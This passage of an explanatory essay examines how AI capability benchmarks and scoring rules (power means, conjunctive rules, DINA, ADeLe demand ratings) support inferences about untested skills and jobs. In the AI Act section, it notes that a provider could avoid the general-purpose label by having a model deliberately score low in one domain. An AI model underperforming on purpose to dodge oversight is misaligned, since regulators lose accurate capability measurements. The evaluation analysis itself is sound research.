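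The Remote Labor Index uses longer jobs. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and took freelancers an average of 29 hours. An AI system passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The last column of this table is an illustration, which gives the success rate per step that would produce each result if every project had ten independent steps:

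| Date | Best result | Projects passed | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 69% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 83% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 92% |

The 2026 figures come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and, for November, from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Fable 5's result covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was complete. If the model had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

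The last column suggests one reason why the scores rose so fast. Scores on long jobs stay near zero while each step is fairly unreliable, then climb steeply as the steps improve. The agents could therefore have had many of the necessary skills when they scored 2.5%, and the later jump to 41.3% could have come from gradual improvement in those skills.

In October 2025, the best scores on the two benchmarks were 47.6% and 2.5%, although both compare AI's work with a professional's. The choice of jobs clearly affects scores a great deal, even within the Remote Labor Index. According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI does best at sound, images such as logos, reports, and finding and organising data. It struggles most with projects in which many files have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side, and it often fails at programming work. The 41.3% is therefore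 weak evidence that AI could design a client's house.

Collecting and grading whole jobs takes a lot of work. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240. They tried detailed marking schemes but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard, so people judge each result as a whole. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert over an hour on average, and evaluating each model required 1,980 comparisons.

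Graders sometimes disagree, too. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Scale Labs, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, reports 94.4% agreement, but graders will usually agree when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. There are also so few projects that Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about six points either way.

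Even tests built from whole projects leave out parts of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, and GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context. When GDPval's makers supplied less context, models did worse. Most jobs include working out what the client wants, which a test with a complete brief doesn't measure.

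### Hiding some components and predicting them

The most direct check on the level inference is to try it where the answer is known. An evaluator tests a system on every component that can be tested, hides some of the results, predicts them from the others and reports the error. Suppose the online shop eventually pays for tests of the four missing components. Someone who makes the level inference would expect the system to do about as well on them as on the first six, where it averaged 94%. A simpler prediction ignores the system's own results and uses the average of other AI systems on each hidden component. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

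| Hidden component | Actual result | Predicted from the other six | Average of other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 88% | 94% | 80% |
| Recognise a false claim | 62% | 94% | 60% |
| Refer unusual cases to a manager | 44% | 94% | 54% |
| Follow a complaint over several weeks | 70% | 94% | 66% |
| Average error | | 28 points | 6 points |

In this example, how hard a component is for AI systems in general is a much better predictor than how well this system did on other components. A better prediction would use both, or ratings of what each task demands. The simple average is still worth reporting, because if a prediction is no more accurate than that average, the system's own results have added nothing to it.

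In this check, the evaluator should hide entire components, because hiding a few tasks from each would leave near-copies of the hidden tasks visible. The evaluator should choose the components at random to avoid selecting those that are easy to predict, and repeat the check with each new generation of models, since training can change which skills go together.

Saban did something similar with his groups of questions. He predicted which groups an omitted model would mostly fail, then measured how often the prediction ranked a group the model mostly failed above one it didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions based on what most other models failed were right 74% of the time, and those based on the most similar model were right 88% of the time. Another method, using the five most similar models, averaged 84% but ranged from 51% for one older model to 100% for another. In a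 strict version of the check, the evaluator would have to judge similarity without using any results from the hidden group.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In Hou and colleagues' study, a model's results on other tasks in the same psychological category barely helped predict its score on a given task.

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call it "unsubstantiated" to assume that results on a few tasks reflect performance on a practically unlimited range of other tasks. They recommend measuring a small number of underlying abilities instead and checking that these predict outcomes that matter. They also write that if a system excelled at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, one could confidently predict how it would do as a general medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. That confidence would be justified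 only if the ability measurements accurately predicted results on medical tasks held back from the evaluation. There is reason to expect large errors, because human doctors' results on one case are only weakly related to their results on the next.

An evaluator can check predictions against hidden results only for components that can be tested. If nobody can devise a test of whether a system recognises false claims, nobody can measure the error in a prediction about that ability. Components that are hard to test may also differ from the rest, for example because developers cannot easily train on them. The error measured on testable components therefore probably understates the error on the others.

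## Can scoring rules make up for unevenness?

An evaluator has to combine a system's results on several components into one level. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one component can offset weakness in another, as in a course where only the average mark counts. Under a conjunctive rule, every component must meet the required standard, as with a driving licence that requires both a theory test and a road test. A conjunctive rule prevents an average from hiding a known weakness. But no rule can correct for a weakness that the tests missed, and tests that group many skills under a few broad headings can miss many weaknesses.

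### Five, five, five and one

Suppose a level has four components, each scored from 0 to 5. One system scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another scores 4 on everything.

| Rule | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 |
| At least 4 in three of the four | pass | pass |
| At least 4 in all four | fail | pass |

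The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/1, so the single low score accounts for most of the divisor. All three means belong to one family:

mean of order p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p = −1. Lowering p moves the result closer to the lowest score. The three-of-four rule is a different kind of compromise, similar to the OECD's requirement that a system have "most aspects" of a level.

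The right scoring rule depends on whether the strengths can make up for the missing skill. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case. Someone who tends to forget what they meant to do can compensate by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help a driver who has never learned to work the controls.

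Conjunctive rules magnify errors in testing. If a system has all four skills but each test wrongly fails it one time in ten, it will pass all four tests only 66% of the time. With ten components, that falls to 35%. An average is steadier because some of the errors cancel out.

The stricter means can also depend heavily on one very low score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied them to ratings that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 in ten areas of human ability. The ratings ranged from 100% in mathematics to 0% in storing long-term memories. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. A true zero would have made the geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaced it with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 40%, so the 16% depends largely on which number replaced the zero.

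A low score may also mean only that a test was hard. Fourati lists GPT-5.1's results on 17 benchmarks, including 94% on one mathematics competition and 1% on a collection of much harder competition problems. The arithmetic mean of the 17 results is 58% and the harmonic mean is 11%. Without the harder collection, the harmonic mean would be 28%. Most people would do very badly on those problems too, so the 1% hardly shows a jagged profile. A strict rule makes sense only if the same score represents a similar achievement on every component.

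Even then, how strictly a mean penalises a weakness depends on the units. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean to combine abilities, but they average the difficulties instead of the level numbers, and each level on their scale is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one below. If 5, 5, 5 and 1 were levels on that scale, the geometric mean would correspond to level 4, the same as the ordinary average of the level numbers, so using it would add no extra penalty for the weakness.

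### When is a model general-purpose?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly as models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, commissioned outside researchers to suggest how to decide which models qualify. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed measuring four broad cognitive domains:

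- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They took a model's level in each domain to be the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They then tried several ways of combining the levels for 15 models, including these:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
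| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of mean. With any of the three means, eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues concluded that one might as well use the arithmetic mean, since it is the simplest.

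Burden and colleagues also tried requiring a certain number of domains to reach the threshold. When every domain had to reach it, the number of qualifying models fell quickly as the threshold rose. Requiring one domain fewer could change the status of several models, because many had similar scores. They suggested three domains out of four as one possibility, reasoning that even the best models have an occasional blind spot. They left the final choice to the authorities, and their proposals are not the Commission's position.

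Burden and colleagues considered 4.0 a sensible threshold because it would include models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's mean in their table is 3.90, just below the threshold, while a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters would qualify with a mean of 4.13.

The strict rule is not necessarily the cautious one here. Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to anyone who wants to be careful about calling a model general-purpose. But the label brings legal duties, so withholding it means that fewer providers have to meet them. A rule that requires every domain to pass also makes the label easy to avoid. If a model were at level 5 in all four domains and the threshold were 4, a provider could avoid the label by deliberately getting the model to score below 4 in one domain. The three-of-four rule would require scores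 below 4 in two domains, and the arithmetic mean would require a total loss of more than four levels.

### Why the profiles looked balanced

Burden and colleagues attributed the small differences between the means to the models' fairly balanced abilities. Small differences are poor evidence of balance, because gaps of one or two levels have little effect on them when the levels are high. A profile of 6, 6, 5 and 4 has an arithmetic mean of 5.25 and a harmonic mean of 5.11, and o1's means differ by about the same amount. When scores are fairly close together, the difference between these two means is roughly the variance divided by the arithmetic mean. For o1, this gives a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 levels across domains.

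Whether 0.9 levels is a lot depends on what a level means. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale so that only a tenth as many people can do tasks one level higher. If the levels worked that way, only a hundredth as many people could do level 6 tasks as level 4 tasks, and o1's profile would be far from smooth.

The choice of domains may also have made the models look more balanced. Burden and colleagues chose their four from a list of 14, leaving out memory, vision, planning and social interaction, among others. GPT-5's ratings covered a wider range of abilities and were much more uneven.

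A domain score could also hide unevenness within the domain. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech, 67% for distinguishing voices and zeros for three other skills, including judging rhythm. A domain level based on a 50% success rate could hide a similar pattern, since a model might solve every problem of some types and none of the others.

The models in the study are old, since GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024. Prunty and colleagues later profiled six AI systems on eight dimensions, using more than 19,000 benchmark questions, and found larger differences between dimensions than between model families. This suggests unevenness even between fairly broad abilities. However, they do not assume that level 3 on one dimension is as demanding as level 3 on another, so some of the differences may come from the scales. They had also merged 16 abilities into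 the eight dimensions, because questions that required one ability often required others. This would hide any unevenness between merged abilities.

To find out whether a domain level hides unevenness, an evaluator needs results for several narrower skills within the domain, on tasks of similar difficulty. Each skill also needs many tasks and repeated attempts. If the skill scores differ by more than noise would produce, averaging has hidden real gaps; otherwise, the domain level is a fair summary.

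Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) collected data of this kind in *GENSTRAT* for one narrow domain, strategy in card games with betting and hidden cards. A program generated 50 games, and 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played 40,412 matches against each other. The researchers used the chips won and lost to estimate each model's overall strength and how much that strength varied from game to game. This variation corresponds to the person-by-task interaction that made pupils' science results so hard to generalise.

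Before correction for noise, the variance from models doing unusually well or badly at particular games was 0.62 times the variance in models' overall strength. Correcting for noise lowered the ratio to 0.34, so nearly half of the apparent unevenness had been chance. But one very weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for much of the variance in overall strength. Without it, the corrected ratio was 0.65, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 1.31. Among models of more similar ability, unevenness within this one domain could therefore be much smaller than the differences in overall strength, or somewhat larger.

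Even so, an overall ranking from 12 randomly chosen games usually agreed closely with the ranking from all 50, so a single score was enough to tell which models were generally better. Checking for unevenness takes much more data. The margin of error was wide even though each model had played each game about 135 times on average.

### Applying the rule to each task

Evaluators can also use a conjunctive rule for individual tasks, by listing the skills each task requires and working backwards from the results. Educational testers do this with cognitive diagnosis models. The best known is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a test taker succeeds at a task only by having every skill the task needs, apart from slips and lucky guesses:

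P(success) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here s is the chance of a slip, g is the chance of a correct guess, and η is 1 if the test taker has all the required skills and 0 otherwise. The chance of success is therefore 1 − s for a test taker who has all the required skills and g for one who lacks any of them, whether one or all.

The table shows which of three skills each task needs in the online shop from the previous section. The last column gives the chance of success for a system that can find orders and calculate but cannot apply the refund policy, assuming a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%.

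| Task | Find the order | Apply the policy | Calculate | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say when a parcel will arrive | needed | | | 90% |
| Decide whether a coat can be returned | needed | needed | | 20% |
| Work out a partial refund | needed | needed | needed | 20% |
| Add up prices in a customer's message | | | needed | 90% |

An evaluator has to infer which skills the system has. Three skills allow eight profiles. Suppose the evaluator considers all eight equally likely at first, and the system passes the parcel and addition tasks but fails the other two. The probability that it lacks only the policy skill is then 55%. If the system had the same results on three different tasks of each kind, the probability would rise to 97%.

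This calculation treats all eight profiles as equally likely, so it treats the skills as unrelated and does not assume that they go together. That makes DINA attractive for AI systems. But the choice of tasks still limits what DINA can reveal. A system that cannot find orders will usually fail both policy tasks whether or not it can apply the policy, so these four tasks could not show whether it can. The evaluator would need another task that supplies the order and asks only about the policy.

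The table also has to be right. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), which uses DINA to study physics students, warns that errors in the table can lead to wrong diagnoses. Such errors are more likely with AI systems, because they may solve a task in a way nobody listed. For example, a system might work out a refund by running a program, even if it can't do the arithmetic without one. For tasks that test takers can solve in several ways, Jo and Wilson describe a variant called DINO, which requires only one of the listed skills.

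Researchers have already applied these methods to language models. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) describes a diagnosis of financial language models based on a table made by experts. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) analysed 2,765 models on 903 difficult mathematics problems, too many to label by hand. They used software to group the problems into 28 skills based on the text of the questions and solutions, then revised the resulting table using the models' results. One problem about the distance from a point to a curve was first assigned only one skill, finding the range of a function. The revised table added solving equations, which the solution also required.

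Even within mathematics, some profiles were uneven. For DeepSeek's models, the average estimated probability of having a skill was 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations. The averages for Qwen models varied much less, with most between 0.55 and 0.75. All these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a single mathematics score can summarize one family of models reasonably well and another poorly.

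"Mastery" is a weak claim in this analysis. On average, a model credited with all the skills for a problem solved it only about half the time, while a model that lacked at least one still succeeded about 15% of the time. Failures that frequent are hard to call slips. More likely, the problems needed skills missing from the table, or the 28 skills were still too broad. A scoring rule can therefore be strict about how skills combine while using a rather loose definition of having them.

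### Reporting the profile

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the results for each component instead of a single level. Morris and colleagues recommend such profiles and think ten to twenty categories are manageable, since fewer might hide important strengths and weaknesses, and many more would be hard to take in. They also suggest that scores for practical skills such as writing and coding may be more useful to the public than scores for cognitive abilities, because few people know what a high score for working memory means for their own work.

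A shorter option is to report the lowest level and name the components that score higher. The system with 5, 5, 5 and 1 would be "Level 1, with Level 5 in three components", followed by the names of those three. A buyer would see the weakness and a safety team would see the strengths, both of which "Level 4" would hide.

If there is room for only one more number, it could measure how much error rates vary between domains. Gans suggests publishing their standard deviation divided by their mean. A system with error rates of 5%, 5%, 5% and 45% has the same average as one with 15% throughout, but this ratio is about 1.15 for the first system and 0 for the second. Readers would know that the first system had a problem in some domain, but not which one.

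Decisions often need a single answer, and this is the main objection to profiles. A provider either has duties under the AI Act or does not, and an employer either gives a task to an AI system or keeps it with a person. But people can apply different rules to the same profile for different decisions. The system with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 might reasonably count as general-purpose under a three-of-four rule and still be unfit for a job that needs all four components. If the evaluator publishes only "Level 4", others cannot apply the rule that fits their decision.

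Prunty and colleagues take this approach to choosing tasks for AI. They asked 410 employees to select the five most important activities in their work and, for each activity, to divide 100 points among the five abilities it needs most. These points become weights. With an ordinary weighted average, the 5, 5, 5, 1 system would score 2.2 for a job with 70% of the weight on the weak component and 5.0 for a job with no weight on it.

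The weights can still miss an essential ability, because each employee gives points only to their top five. Prunty and colleagues accept that their scores compare options and do not test whether a system is good enough for a task. They recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

These rules can use only the components that someone has measured. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of their original 18 abilities, including remembering to do something later, because the two AI models used as raters gave conflicting scores for how much each question required them. A shop that needs a system to remember to follow up a complaint next month would learn nothing about that ability from the profile.

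If nobody had tested the weak component in the invented profile, the scores would be 5, 5 and 5. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means would all be 5.0, and the system would pass a rule that required at least 4 on every component. Any inference about the untested component would have to rely on its correlation with the others. In the statistical model used earlier, if skills correlate at 0.5, relaxing the rule from five passes out of five to at least four lowers the chance of having a sixth skill from 0.86 to an average of 0.79. If the skills are unrelated, the choice of rule does not affect that chance.

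## Can ratings of task demands predict the untested tasks?

Even when nobody has tested a component, an evaluator can look at what it requires. If a task requires a lot of logical reasoning and little else, a system's results on other tasks that require about as much logical reasoning should help predict how it will do, even if the tasks have different subjects. A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability a task requires, made independently of who attempts it. Researchers have used demand levels to predict whether language models will answer particular questions correctly. The predictions were good for familiar kinds of question and noticeably worse for benchmarks that were new to the predictor.

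### From ratings to abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ADeLe method, short for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the work in 2026, and the framework for the Joint Research Centre in the previous section also drew on it.

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two cover how unusual a task is and its volume, which make the task harder without requiring more ability. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten additions that must all be right are harder than one, but they need no more skill at arithmetic.

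Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example tasks per level. In a classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The method then works like this:

1. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A 19th number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.
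2. Fifteen language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, answered the questions.
3. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They then worked out how often a model succeeded at each level.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. Separately, they trained a predictor for each model. It takes the 19 numbers for a question and gives the chance that the model will answer it correctly.

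For natural science, 3,785 questions passed the filter in step 3. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the 699 level 5 questions 500 times each, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. An ability estimated this way depends much less than an average does on how many hard questions a benchmark includes.

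An ability of 4.3 means only that the model should get about half of the questions at that level right, which is close to what PISA expects of a student who has just reached a level.

### A different assumption

For people, the level inference relies on skill co-occurrence. ADeLe doesn't need it, because the evaluator estimates each ability from one system's own results, and any combination of abilities is possible. Here are invented figures for three components of the online shop's descriptor:

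| | Understanding other minds | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | Applied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Demand: apply the refund policy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Demand: recognise a false claim | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Demand: refer unusual cases to a manager | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The system's abilities exceed every demand of the refund policy. Each of the other two components has one demand that exceeds the matching ability, so an evaluator should expect frequent failures on both, even without testing them. Someone who assumed that a system strong in one skill is strong in others would have expected it to do well on all three.

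Predicting untested tasks from demand ratings assumes that the ratings capture what makes a task hard for the system. Two tasks with identical ratings should then be about equally hard for it, whatever their subject. If something that no rubric covers makes one of them much harder, the prediction will be wrong.

The ability profile also keeps a small part of the old assumption about difficulty order, since it treats a system that can handle level 4 of a demand as even better at level 3. The predictor in step 5, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), is more flexible because it can learn that a particular model does worse at level 3 than at level 4.

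### How accurate were the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others that use the text of the question. One represents the text by averaging numbers that stand for its words. The other is an 8-billion-parameter language model that they trained to predict success directly. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, they added a much simpler predictor, which uses only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

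This table shows the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 19 demand ratings | Averaged words | Trained language model | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.729 |
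| Tasks left out of the training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.704 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted as well as the trained language model. Once the ratings existed, training a predictor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for the language model. The ratings were more accurate on unfamiliar material, where the two text-based predictors got much worse.

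The last row matters most for the level inference, because leaving out a whole benchmark is close to hiding a whole component. The predictor scored 0.747 there, so it put about one pair in four in the wrong order. That is useful, but the single difficulty rating scored 0.699, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the full set of ratings. For two of the DeepSeek reasoning models, the single rating did slightly better than the full set. Much of the predictive power on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from how hard a question is overall, and less from which abilities it needs. A single rating also cannot explain a failure, which is half the purpose of ADeLe.

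Predictions worsened the most for the reasoning models on new benchmarks. The demand ratings scored 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for o1, hardly better than the trained language model's 0.704. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy. If a model gets nearly everything right, its few failures may be due to bad luck or faulty questions, which demand ratings would not predict.

The ratings had a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely predicted chances match actual success rates. If a well-calibrated predictor gives 100 questions a 70% chance each, the model should get about 70 right. On new benchmarks, the average error was about 4 percentage points for the demand ratings, 9 for the single difficulty rating and 12 for the trained language model. Forecasts for individual benchmarks can still be poor, because a predictor may be too optimistic about one and too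 pessimistic about another.

All 18 scales may not be necessary. With only the six most useful numbers, the score on new benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as with all 19. But the most useful scales differed between model families, so an evaluator could not safely drop the others for a new model.

### Predicting from the profile alone

The predictor in step 5 never uses the ability profile. It learns directly from the ratings and from the model's past answers. A person comparing a profile with a task, as in the online shop example, does something simpler, and Zhou and colleagues tested a formula for it. For each scale, it turns the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success:

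chance = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

The formula then combines the 18 chances and the chance of a lucky guess using the power mean from the previous section. The best of three versions used p = 0.25, which lets low chances reduce the result slightly less than the geometric mean does. It scored 0.757, and its predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The trained predictor scored 0.839 and was off by about one point.

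The calibration may be poor partly because averaging over so many scales hides a serious weakness. Suppose a system's ability is three levels above the demand on 17 scales and three levels below it on the 18th. Its chances are then 95% on each of the 17 and 5% on the last. Leaving guessing aside, the geometric mean is 81%, but the system will nearly always fail if the task requires the missing ability. Multiplying the chances would give about 2%, which is far too low for tasks where other abilities can compensate. The ratings show how much of each ability a task needs, but not whether another ability could make up for it.

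### Where the ratings fall short

The rubrics omit some things that affect a model's success. Zhou and colleagues point out that two phrasings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. The reversed-digit task in Hou and colleagues' study might pose a similar problem. Reversing three digits and repeating nine digits would probably both get low ratings on every scale, but many models could do only one of the two.

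Training data is another hidden influence on performance. A model may have memorised a common question, so the rater uses a rubric to score how unusual each task is. But the rater can only estimate this, and doesn't know what a developer chose to train on.

GPT-4o's ratings seem fairly sound. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index for which researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The predictions were about as accurate when another large model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rating. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might have underrated the questions it could not answer, but the supplement reports almost no connection between its failures and its disagreements with the human raters.

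People and GPT-4o agree in their ratings, which shows that they apply the rubrics in the same way, but not that the rubrics describe what is hard for AI systems. On a few questions, both gave the highest rating for the knowledge required, and GPT-4o then answered correctly.

The ratings fail most clearly on spatial reasoning. When each scale was tested only on questions where no other demand was rated higher, models generally did worse as the rating rose, except on the spatial scale. Zhou and colleagues attribute this exception to the benchmarks, which contained few spatial questions. The filter left about 620 questions for spatial reasoning and about 340 for understanding other minds, compared with about 7,000 for applied knowledge. An evaluator who wants to know whether the shop's system can recognise a false claim would be relying on the scale for understanding other minds, which is one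 of the least tested.

The filter can also distort ability profiles, and the problem is worst for very uneven ones, where the method is most needed. The filter removes questions that place a higher demand on another ability, but keeps those where the other demand is equal or slightly lower. Suppose that half of the level 4 logic questions also need level 3 spatial reasoning, and that a system is excellent at logic but can't do spatial reasoning at all. It will fail that half, so its logic ability will be estimated at about 4, even though it might have solved all the questions if they had required only logic.

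### Beyond level 5

The first version of ADeLe has no ratings above "5 or more", and few good questions even at that level. This was already a problem when evaluating o1. Evaluators have since extended the profiles to 21 language models, though none from the Claude family. Scores have risen fairly steadily with release date, and by 2026 at least one model had passed level 5 in every group of scales.

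A score above 5 is an extrapolation, because it means that the curve would cross 50% somewhere beyond the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues make the curve fall eventually by adding an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and giving it half of the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to get a curve, but the exact score of a model that still does well at level 5 then depends partly on a point that nobody measured. The random forest treats every question at level 5 or above alike, so it can't predict that the AI model will fail a much harder question.

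Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to "10 or more", for questions that reach the top level of the first set. Old ratings would stay valid, and new models could be scored on questions that are difficult for them.

Harder questions would still leave out some kinds of task. All the questions are text, and the models answered them without tools. The 18 scales do not cover navigation or working with images, and few of the questions involve acting and adapting over many steps. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did not abandon failing approaches, a weakness that a single written question can hardly test for.

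### What share of humanity could do this?

The levels are also hard to interpret, because a number such as 4 doesn't show how many people could do the task. The ADeLe rubrics use a rule of thumb for this. At level 3, for example, a random group of 1,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets the question right, which means about one person in 300 could answer it.

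In February 2026, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace the rule of thumb with measurements. They define the level of a question as:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. They estimate B separately for each scale, because one step in logic may not be as large as one step in knowledge. The choice of B makes a big difference:

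| Level | If B = 10 | If B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person in 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 243 |

Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started from published results on tests such as PISA and TIMSS, another international school test. They gave a language model each question, a description of the test-takers and the share who succeeded, then asked it to estimate the share for the whole world. The model had to allow for factors such as differences in schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

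They checked this where they could by giving the language model one group's results, such as those of an age group, and asking it to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the order of difficulty mostly stayed the same. But going from one group of test takers to all of them is a much smaller step than going from 15-year-olds in PISA to all living adults and children, and there is no true answer to check the larger step against.

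The levels that few people reach are the hardest to calibrate. If B is 10, only one in 100,000 people would succeed at level 5. Estimating that rate to within about 20% would take around 100 successes, or about 10 million test takers. Multiple-choice questions make calibration harder still. With four options, a quarter of people succeed by guessing, so the raw success rate would never put a question above level 0.6. School tests have few questions that almost everyone fails, so the upper levels, where the strongest AI systems are, depend heavily on extrapolation from the lower ones.

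Rarity is also not quite the same as difficulty. With B = 10, a question about the name of a town's main street would be at level 5 if all 80,000 residents could answer it and nobody else could. For knowledge, a high level may mean that few people have studied a subject, even if those who have find the question easy.

### Matching systems to jobs

If evaluators could rate workplace tasks on the same scales as benchmark questions, they could predict which jobs a system would do well. Prunty and colleagues took up this idea in August 2026, using their own set of abilities and ADeLe's way of rating questions. They compare it to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful for predicting a jump at a new height than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all bars so far.

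The researchers could not rate the workplace tasks directly. Most jobs have no collection of written tasks for a program to rate, and employees could hardly rate every task they do. The researchers therefore relied on the importance points from the 410 employees in six occupational fields. They argue that employees know their own work even if they know little about AI.

However, the employees rated how important each ability is to their work, not the level the work demands. A cashier and an actuary might both give 40 of their 100 points to working with numbers, although the actuary needs a far higher level. A system with modest numerical ability would get the same credit for it in both jobs.

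Prunty and colleagues describe validating the ability profiles by creating synthetic agents with known abilities and checking whether the method could recover those abilities. This is a sensible first test, but the researchers built the agents to succeed or fail according to the rated demands, so it cannot show whether real AI systems do the same. It also doesn't compare the suitability scores with how well the six systems do the work. Pilots would provide that comparison if employers also tried some tasks with low scores.

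The employees also gave rather similar answers for different activities, describing them as relying on a shared core of abilities. If that is accurate, the scores should be more useful for judging which system is generally more suitable than for judging which jobs suit a particular system.

### Descriptors written for AI systems

Job descriptions written for people leave out the basic abilities that employers take for granted. Prunty and colleagues point out that nobody can assume these abilities in an AI system. A descriptor for an AI system would therefore have to list abilities that would look absurd on a human certificate, such as "notices when two instructions contradict each other".

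Another option is to identify the important abilities through factor analysis, as psychologists did for people. Zhou's group, the ADeLe Team, argues that this works badly for AI because it misses any ability that all the tested models have or all lack, and because the results change with each new generation of models. The team therefore prefers to define the abilities in advance. It considers the exact choice less important than checking how well the resulting ratings predict performance, which is reasonable as long as researchers do check.

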